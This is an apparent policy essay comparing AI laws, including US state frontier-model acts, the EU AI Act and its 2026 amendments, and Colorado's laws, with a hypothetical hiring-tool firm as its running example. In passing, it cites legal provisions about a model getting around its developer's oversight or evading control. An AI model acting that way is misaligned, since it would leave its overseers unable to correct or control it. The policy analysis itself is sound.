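Much of the case for frontier rules still holds despite this criticism. A biological attack would kill people alive today, which is reason enough to guard against one without counting future generations. Legislators also have to rank harms, and they can reasonably treat an irreversible disaster differently from an unfair rejection. Gondwe, Müller and Spielkamp are more persuasive when they argue against leaving that ranking to the companies.

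### Milder versions

Other proposals drop the approval stage. One would give every deployer the same basic duties of notice, assessment and redress. Accountable Tech and its partners include such a minimum in their own plan. They take it from the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which calls for safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. "All AI can and should verifiably comply with these principles", they write. Deployers would tell people when they are dealing with AI, outline how it works and give them an easy way to complain.

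AlgorithmWatch is developing fundamental rights impact assessments, which evaluate a system's risks to people's rights, draw on a range of outside views and state the limits of the method. Brennan and colleagues would add a right to override a system's decisions and give councils of affected people a say in whether an organisation uses the system. Under rules like these, the hiring firm could start selling its tool without anyone's approval, but each employer would have to tell applicants about the tool and let them request a review by a person.

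Use-based rules without size exemptions are narrower than oversight of all AI. They would cover every hiring tool, however small its maker, but not spam filters. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first American law to regulate automated hiring tools, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). The EU and Colorado have since passed broader laws that also regulate AI according to its use.

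Some supporters want these protections alongside frontier rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, accept that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary but call them "wholly incomplete". Regulatory debt, in their sense, builds up when a government keeps stretching laws written for other industries instead of passing new ones. They want Congress to create an expert agency with rules on safety testing, competition and data protection. They also point out that FINRA, the brokers' regulator that Google and Hassabis take as a model, enforces federal securities laws that go back nearly a century, while a FINRA for AI would have no comparable body of law to enforce.

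### Regulating uses instead of technology

Wang and Barocas give the most careful argument for ignoring a model's size. They recommend that regulators target the uses and effects of AI systems, and rarely rely on technical proxies such as training compute.

Their reasoning again depends on the difference between predictive and generative systems. Predictive tools for hiring, credit and tenant screening help someone make a decision about a person, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and privacy. A generative model can do that too, but it can also write children's stories, contracts or code. These uses have little in common except the technical properties of the model. Rules based on those properties end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A compute threshold could miss a misinformation bot that uses little compute and catch a large climate model.

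Companies can also redesign a product to escape a technical definition. Wang and Barocas give the example of the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be just as risky.

They would still allow technical proxies where rules that ignore the technology are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question. The risk must also be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits must outweigh its harms. They think catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons could justify such rules, which leaves room for a frontier threshold. Sexual deepfakes of real people might also qualify, in which case the rule would require filters in image generators, including small ones.

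Supporters of overseeing every deployment also ask regulators to look beyond AI when guarding against biological weapons. An attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as advice, so controls on who can buy dangerous biological materials might stop an attack whichever model the attacker had consulted.

This is a strong argument against exempting a hiring tool just because it runs on a small model, but it offers less support for a single law covering every deployment. Wang and Barocas warn against combining copyright, defamation and weapons control in one AI policy, because each field has its own legal tests and experts.

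### Too much software, too few inspectors

Oversight of every AI deployment, taken literally, would include spelling checkers and perhaps a spreadsheet formula that sorts invoices. It would burden many more fairly harmless systems than a rule limited to frontier models, and the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that even a definition of frontier models can burden some if legislators draw it too broadly.

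Supporters can answer by defining the rule by a system's effects on people. It would then cover a spreadsheet formula that rejected benefit claims but not a huge model that suggested recipes. That seems right, since a claimant loses the same money whether a formula or a large model rejects the claim. Accountable Tech and its partners reply instead that compliance "will look different for different systems". Under that approach, the maker of a spelling checker might have to do very little, but would still have to find out what the rule required, possibly by paying a lawyer.

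Defining the rule by effects is the better answer, although "every deployment" then means only every deployment that could seriously affect someone. People would still argue about borderline cases, as they did over HB 1709 in Texas.

Even then, regulators could not inspect everything. Brennan and colleagues counted only two federal agencies known in January 2025 to have the in-house ability to detect, investigate and remedy violations involving AI, the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Both had since cut their teams significantly.

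Brennan and her co-authors want more staff, and they favour outright bans because these are easier to enforce. An inspector enforcing a ban on emotion recognition only has to find out whether an employer uses it, which takes far less skill than judging whether a 200-page audit is sound. Hartzog and colleagues would share the work more widely by protecting researchers and whistleblowers and letting injured people sue. They see a possible role for a new federal agency that lends expertise to the existing ones.

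Prior approval is harder to defend on this point, because someone has to read each application before the product goes on sale. New York City's public advocate says more than 2,000 start-ups have been founded there. If each submitted one product a year and a review took one examiner a week, the city would need just over 40 examiners. It could afford that, but a week is not long to test a hiring tool properly, and harmless products would have to wait in the same queue. The employers, landlords and hospitals that use such products far outnumber the start-ups, so checking each deployment separately would take many more people.

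### Paperwork without safety

Some of the sharpest critics of blanket duties want stricter rules. Hartzog and colleagues classify transparency, bias reduction, ethics codes and individual control over data as "half measures", useful only alongside something stronger. They say companies have already diluted privacy law into "a managerial box-checking exercise". An applicant could read a hiring firm's full account of its tool and still have no power to change the result.

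Accountable Tech and its partners agree that systems built mainly on audits tend to strengthen large companies and overburden small businesses. Andreessen Horowitz makes a similar point about compliance costs. Accountable Tech and its partners still include a yearly audit in their own plan. They distrust audits that a company carries out itself or buys from a vendor, and would require independent ones, but those would be expensive for the company too.

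A weak requirement can also displace a better one. The AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* argued that a federal mandate focused on transparency, like the one proposed by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, could undermine state efforts to stop abusive uses of AI.

Hartzog and his co-authors would rather impose substantive duties. A duty of loyalty would forbid a company to use people's data or design its technology in ways that substantially conflict with their interests. That could work well for a companion chatbot, but it fits a hiring tool badly, because any tool that ranks applicants will disappoint most of them. A duty of care, which would require reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, fits hiring tools better.

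Even a duty of care can be reduced to paperwork. Connecticut's Senate passed a bill in April 2024 that would have required deployers of high-risk systems to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. As Hartzog and his co-authors describe it, the bill presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it met requirements such as running a risk management programme and completing impact assessments. A rejected applicant could have challenged that presumption, but the company's completed forms would have counted in its favour from the start. Hartzog and his co-authors therefore also want bans, and they see licensing as one way to make companies justify a system before entering the market.

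Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, doubt that rules for individual products can do much. They call such efforts "decoys" because arguments about bias or safety features distract from the few companies and investors gaining control of chips, data centres and finance. They criticise the EU's AI Act for often trusting companies to assess the risks of their own systems. They think stronger antitrust enforcement and higher taxes on capital gains would do more. But an antitrust case against a cloud provider would not help an applicant unfairly rejected by a twelve-person firm's tool.

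## American rules aimed only at the most advanced models

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that puts safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models and leaves everyone else under existing law. The three laws share most of their wording and grew out of a much stricter California bill that failed in 2024.

### SB 1047 and the veto

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have applied to developers of models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training began, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a safety protocol and a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess the model's dangers, and it could not have released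 a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have updated the definition of a covered model. Fines could have reached 10% of the model's computing cost for a first offence and 30% for later ones, or $20 million and $60 million on a $200 million training run.

SB 1047 was strict even by European standards. It included a compulsory shutdown switch and duties on companies that rent out computing power. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that EU legislators never considered either measure.

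Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He warned that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large and expensive models, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", he wrote. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This second objection is the argument for regulating AI by its use. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) praised other bills that addressed present dangers such as deepfakes and threats to online privacy.

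Neither objection is a strong reason to have no frontier law. A legislature could widen the bill if small models can be dangerous too, and it could pass separate rules for hiring tools if they are needed. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting. Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, along those lines, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

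Both of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53. It uses the same compute threshold, adds a revenue threshold that further limits which developers face its strictest duties, and does not take into account how a model is used. But a badly placed threshold matters less under SB 53, because developers who cross it mostly have to publish documents, whereas SB 1047 could have barred them from releasing a model.

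### Who the three laws cover

The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains or starts to train one is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds, which sort developers into three groups: non-frontier, smaller frontier and large frontier.

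A developer below the compute threshold has no obligations under these laws, however much it earns. The California and New York definitions seem to exempt the hiring firm even if it started from a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, because they depend on how much computing power the developer itself used.

Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold have light duties. When they release a model, they must publish a short transparency report that lists their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the model's languages and output types, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. They must report critical safety incidents to the state and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also forbid them to retaliate against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger.

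Several published summaries omit smaller frontier developers. CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and the law firm briefing *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, from McDermott, describes the Illinois bill as applying to large developers. The legislative texts apply the lighter duties to every frontier developer. The summaries are more accurate about enforcement, because the civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers. A smaller company that concealed an incident would break the law without risking one of these fines, although a California employee who suffered retaliation could still sue the company.

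Legislators meant the revenue threshold to spare start-ups that could not afford compliance, but it also exempts some companies that could easily afford it. A laboratory might raise $3 billion from investors and spend much of it on training before selling anything. With no revenue, it could release a frontier model without publishing any assessment of the model's dangers.

Few companies are in either group so far. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations, according to CSIS: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Outside estimates like these do not determine who owes the duties, and developers know their own figures. A company cannot avoid the laws by moving its offices, because they reach any developer whose models people in those states can use. In effect, that means every major developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois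 Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

### What a large developer must do

A large developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". In it, the company explains how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, what it does if the model has them, whether outsiders test the model and how it protects the parameters from theft. The framework must also cover models the company uses internally, including the risk that one gets around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

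None of the laws sets a minimum safety standard. Each company chooses its own thresholds and precautions, and the state can fine it for breaking the promises it makes. That gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. New York's legislators tried to limit this by requiring a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one.

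With each release, a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments to the transparency report and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
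| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Large developers |
| Filing with the state | None | Every two years, with a fee; large developers | Every year, with a fee; large developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

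The Illinois column follows the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Law firms disagree about its dates: Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2028 for the framework and audits, while McDermott also puts transparency reporting in 2028. The Senate's text sets the 2028 date only for the framework and the audit, so the short transparency reports and the incident reports should begin when the act takes effect. A large developer's transparency report must also summarize assessments made under its framework, and that requirement can hardly apply until the framework is due.

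The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The act gives the state no power to refuse it because a model is dangerous, so the requirement only slightly resembles a licence. An office within the Department of Financial Services collects the statements, and the large developers share its costs. The office can also write rules that add reporting requirements, a power that no California agency has under SB 53.

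Only California's law is in force so far, and it has produced little public evidence. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The first anonymized summary of them is due by 1 January 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many incidents companies have reported, if any.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The three laws define catastrophic risk in almost identical terms. A frontier model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

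- giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find in a similar form elsewhere does not count, nor do lawful federal government activities or a fall in a company's share price.

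Most harms that worry advocates of wider oversight therefore fall outside these laws, even when a frontier model causes them. A hiring tool could unfairly reject a million people without creating a catastrophic risk. Fraud by AI agents would qualify only on an enormous scale. For example, 10,000 thefts of $5,000 each total $50 million, a twentieth of the threshold, and a court might not treat them as one incident.

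Some dangers that frontier laws are meant to address are missing too. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step in an attack on a power grid, the attack would probably not fit the second item on the list, because humans would be overseeing the model. In July 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 still covered models that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, and it counted harm from a whole "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from one incident. The final text lowered the victim threshold from more than 100 to more than 50 but dropped both phrases.

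The definition of a reportable incident also narrowed. Under the July draft, any unauthorized access to a model's parameters counted, but under the signed law, a theft of the parameters counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign government could steal a frontier model and California might not learn of it until someone was hurt. This is the hardest part of the narrowing to defend, because an early warning about a theft would burden the company very little and could give others time to prepare.

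### Outside audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes its yearly independent audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. Both states had considered requiring audits. California's July draft would have required them from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but legislators removed the requirement by September. New York's bill lost its audit requirement after fierce opposition, according to CSIS.

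In Illinois, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must have experience working with specialists in frontier safety. The audit report covers whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has fallen short and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

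The auditor checks compliance with the act, which mostly means checking whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. The audit still addresses a weakness in the California law, under which the attorney general has to discover a broken promise from documents the company wrote. Illinois starts audits two years earlier than California had planned, and it may be hard to find auditors by 2028 who know frontier models well and have no financial tie to the few companies that build them.

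### How the laws lost their reach over smaller models

New York's legislature passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Its second definition of a frontier model covered distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to give it much of the larger model's ability. A distilled model would have counted if it cost at least $5 million in compute, regardless of its total number of operations.

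Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act does not ban releases or mention distillation.

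CSIS suggests that the distillation clause was a response to DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. It thinks legislators probably dropped the clause because naming one technique would miss small, powerful models made in other ways. A simpler possibility is that the clause disappeared without anyone specifically deciding against it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53, which had no such clause. The amendment then repealed and replaced the entire original article.

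The loss was also smaller than it looks. According to National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the original act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. The act could have covered a small model from a rich laboratory, but a start-up that distilled a dangerous model for $6 million would still have been exempt. Similarly, a Michigan bill, HB 4668, would cover models that cost more than $5 million in compute, but only if the developer had spent over $100 million on models within a year.

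California dropped two provisions that appeared in the July 2025 draft of SB 53. The first would have let the state attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The second would have required the attorney general to report promptly to the Legislature, with a plan for addressing the risk, on finding that poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. Neither provision would have let the attorney general extend the law to those developers without new legislation.

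The Department of Technology will advise the Legislature each year on whether to update the definitions. The act tells it to focus on models "at the frontier" and "well-resourced" companies, which steers it away from the small developers that worried Newsom. In the act's findings, legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be necessary, but nobody has a specific duty to tell them if that happens.

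### Federal action in 2026

The Trump administration opposed state AI laws in 2025 and had little interest in federal rules for frontier models. That changed after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. CSIS reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order so that such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe".

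The executive order that followed in June was milder. It set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. Crowell & Moring note that the order leaves the director of the National Security Agency to determine which models it covers. It sets no compute threshold. This is closer to the capability threshold that OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023 than anything in the state laws, but the public cannot see where the threshold is. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

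On 12 June the government went much further, using its existing export control powers to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, a model of the same class that Anthropic had launched for general use three days earlier. Anthropic had to withdraw both models and could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

An October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that all this amounts to licensing in practice. That is plausible because a company that has watched a rival lose its two best products for 19 days will hesitate to refuse a voluntary test or ignore a request to delay. If refusing could prevent a product launch, the government's approval has much of the effect of a licence.

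A company applying for an ordinary licence, however, knows what it must prove, how long the decision should take and where to appeal. Developers of frontier models have no published test to pass, and two interventions in one summer may not become a settled practice. The lack of rules is a problem for both sides of the wider debate, because developers cannot plan around a standard they have not seen, and the public cannot check whether the government stopped a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

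Small developers get less certainty from this arrangement than from the state laws. A start-up can work out before training whether it will pass the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations, which the Center for Data Innovation reports a draft House bill would also use. But it can't know whether officials will consider its model a security risk. A government that judges models by their abilities could intervene against a cheap model from a company of twelve people. Newsom raised this case in 2024, and the state laws still don't cover it.

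## Laws that reach AI systems of any size

The hiring firm has no obligations under the American frontier laws, but it will have many if it sells its tool in Europe. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI by its use and also sets compute thresholds for general-purpose models, so it combines both approaches. Colorado passed a law based only on use in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. In 2026 the EU postponed its main rules on use but kept its rules on general-purpose models on schedule.

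### What the EU requires at each level

The Act has five tiers, and a company can fall into several at once.

| Tier | What triggers it | Applies from | The hiring firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | A listed practice, such as social scoring | February 2025; two more bans from 2 December 2026 | Affected only if it adds a banned feature |
| High-risk uses | A listed use, such as hiring, or a safety role in a regulated product | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products | Full duties as the tool's provider |
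| Transparency | Chatbots and AI-generated media | 2 August 2026 | Affected only if its tool talks to applicants |
| General-purpose models | About 10^23 training operations | August 2025 | No duties, because its fine-tuning is too small |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | August 2025 | No duties |

The bans apply to everyone, however small, and cover practices such as scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. A company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. A hiring tool that judged applicants' emotions from their faces would probably break the ban on emotion recognition at work. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the 2026 amendments, legislators added two bans, on "nudifier" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material,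 which bring the total to ten and apply from 2 December 2026.

Most of the firm's work comes from the high-risk rules. Once they apply, it must have a process for finding and reducing risks, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, and build the tool so that it keeps logs and lets a person override it. It also needs a quality management system, with written procedures for areas such as design, testing and incident reporting. The firm then assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration and enters the tool in an EU database. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor, so no official has to approve the hiring tool before it goes on sale. Self-assessment is much milder than the proof of safety that Accountable Tech and its partners want.

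Each employer must follow the firm's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants that it uses the tool. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain what part the tool played. Public bodies must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using most high-risk systems, but ordinary private employers do not have to.

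A company can avoid the high-risk duties for a listed use if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The company must still record its reasons and register the system. The Commission proposed dropping this registration, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a simpler form, according to the law firm Cooley. The hiring firm cannot use the exemption, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

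The transparency rules are lighter. If the firm added a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, it would have to make clear that they were talking to a machine. Companies that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect.

A further duty covers every organisation that makes or uses AI in its work, even if the AI is only a spelling checker. It is the closest the EU has come to overseeing every deployment. The Act originally required these organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since July 2026 they only have to take measures to support it, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. In the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), EU legislators explained that the stricter version burdened smaller enterprises in particular.

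Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. That is a thousandth of the American states' threshold. At the chip speed Heim and Koessler used, a university laboratory could reach it in a year with about ten A100s. The developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, it generally needs only the copyright policy and the summary.

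The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, and considers evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users when it does. Whether or not their models are open, developers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models must test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These requirements go further than California's. Experts disagree about whether 10^25 is the right figure.

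Both tiers apply when a small company builds a high-risk system on somebody else's general-purpose model. The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing what information and help the supplier will provide. It exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. On paper, then, the hiring firm can expect such an agreement from the developer of its open-weight model, but it is hard to see how a developer could sign one with each of the thousands of strangers who have downloaded its model.

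### The Omnibus of 2026

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records Parliament's approval on 16 June 2026. The Council, which represents national governments, gave its approval on 29 June. The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, six days before companies would have had to start complying with the high-risk rules for listed uses.

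Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI used as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device or a toy, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legislators wrote in the law's preamble that they delayed the rules mainly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that show companies what counts as compliance, and because national governments had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. They added that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs.

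For some products, the delay may last beyond the new deadlines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system already on the market by the deadline falls under the high-risk rules only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards. The exemption covers the whole model line, so if the hiring firm sold a single copy in November 2027, it could keep selling the same design for years without high-risk duties. It would also have a reason to avoid major improvements. If it later discovered that the tool treated older applicants unfairly, a thorough redesign could trigger the full set of duties. Discrimination law would still apply, but this is an odd incentive for a safety law. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

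The Omnibus also gives a new class of "small mid-cap" companies the help previously reserved for small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees. Small mid-caps have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million. Companies in both groups can use a simplified documentation form, get priority access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised schemes for testing new systems), and scale their quality management to their size.

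Smaller companies also face lower maximum fines. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum is either €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for smaller ones. For a company with 600 staff and a turnover of €100 million, the maximum has therefore dropped from €15 million to €3 million.

None of this exempts a small company from the high-risk rules. Legislators wrote that providers of any size must keep the rigour and level of protection the Act requires. But the hiring firm can now use a simplified way of setting up a quality management system. This option used to be open only to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, so a firm with a dozen did not qualify. It is now open to all small and medium-sized enterprises.

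The same law makes some oversight easier. Companies may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if no other data will do. The Act originally gave this permission only to makers of high-risk systems, but an employer can now use it to check a tool it has bought. Parliament and the Council kept the strict necessity test, which the Commission had wanted to loosen. They also gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, clearer powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

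The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the changes as part of a wider campaign to simplify EU law, which followed reports on European competitiveness by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. Industry groups had also pressed for relief. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026) says the association told policymakers that its members found the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies. ACT welcomed the result but thinks gaps remain.

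### Colorado's first law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated AI systems by how they were used and set no compute threshold. It covered any system that was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision" about a person's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination.

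In a case brought by the attorney general, the court would presume that a company had taken reasonable care if it had met the other requirements of Colorado's 2024 AI act. For deployers, these included running a risk management programme, completing an impact assessment at least once a year, and notifying the people affected. Anyone who received an adverse decision could learn the main reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. According to the act's official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a deployer that discovered its system had discriminated also had to tell the attorney general within 90 days.

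According to National Law Review, the act did not require deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees to have a risk programme, an impact assessment or website notices, provided they did not train the system on their own data. They still owed a duty of care and had to notify applicants. The hiring firm has only twelve employees, but it would not have been exempt because it is a developer.

Governor Jared Polis, a former internet entrepreneur, signed the bill on 17 May 2024 while criticising its "complex compliance regime". His administration had wanted a task force instead. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) reports that the attorney general's office told legislators the bill might have too few guardrails. Connecticut's governor had threatened to veto a matching bill, so Colorado would have to go first, without Connecticut.

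A week after the signing, business groups representing thousands of companies complained to Polis that legislators had left most of their concerns unaddressed (AFSA, *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis*, 2024). On 13 June Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, published a joint letter promising to revise the act (State of Colorado, 2024). They wrote that companies feared "prohibitively high costs", and proposed to cover only the riskiest systems, concentrate on developers instead of small deployers, and replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact. The act had been signed less than a month earlier, and its duties would not start until February 2026.

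### Liability and the replacement act

During the legislature's special session in August 2025, consumer advocates and some technology companies reached a tentative deal on a Sunday, but it had collapsed by Monday (The Colorado Sun, 2025). Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* attributes the collapse to a provision on joint and several liability, which would have let a victim collect full damages from either the developer or the deployer. The original draft protected companies in some circumstances, but Rodriguez removed those protections on the Senate floor.

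Rodriguez blamed the technology industry, saying it would rather go back to the 2024 act than accept a deal that consumer groups, educators, labour and business had supported. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, replied that the deal "fell short", the Kiowa County Press reported. Legislators then changed only the start date, moving it to 30 June 2026.

Before that date, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. The attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement, and a federal court then ordered the pause. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the order also covers any replacement passed in the same session and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.

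Polis signed that replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, after both chambers passed it by large majorities. It removes the duty of care, risk programmes and impact assessments. From January 2027, a deployer must instead tell people when it uses automated technology to materially influence a consequential decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the technology's role in it. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to change the decision and may not simply defer to the machine.

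A developer must tell its customers what the system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, where it is known to fail and how to review its results. Both must keep records for three years. The act also voids any contract that shifts the cost of one side's discrimination to the other, so a large employer could not make the twelve-person firm pay for the employer's misuse of the tool.

SB 26-189 has no exemption for small deployers, but the old exemption mostly covered duties that no longer exist. A shop with five employees already owed applicants notice and an explanation under the 2024 act. If it uses a hiring tool to rank candidates, it will now have to write to everyone it rejects, which could be tedious, but it won't have to do a risk assessment. The law excludes spelling checkers, spam filters and ordinary spreadsheets that people analyse by hand.

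Enforcement looks limited. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the act, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem before doing so, if a fix is possible. The Colorado General Assembly gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 financial year, assuming that it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days of work a week, to cover every bank, landlord, insurer and employer in Colorado that uses such tools. Applicants can still sue under older discrimination law.

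### China's rules for public services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A company that provides a covered service must use lawful training data, protect users' personal information, handle complaints and keep banned political content out of its results. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

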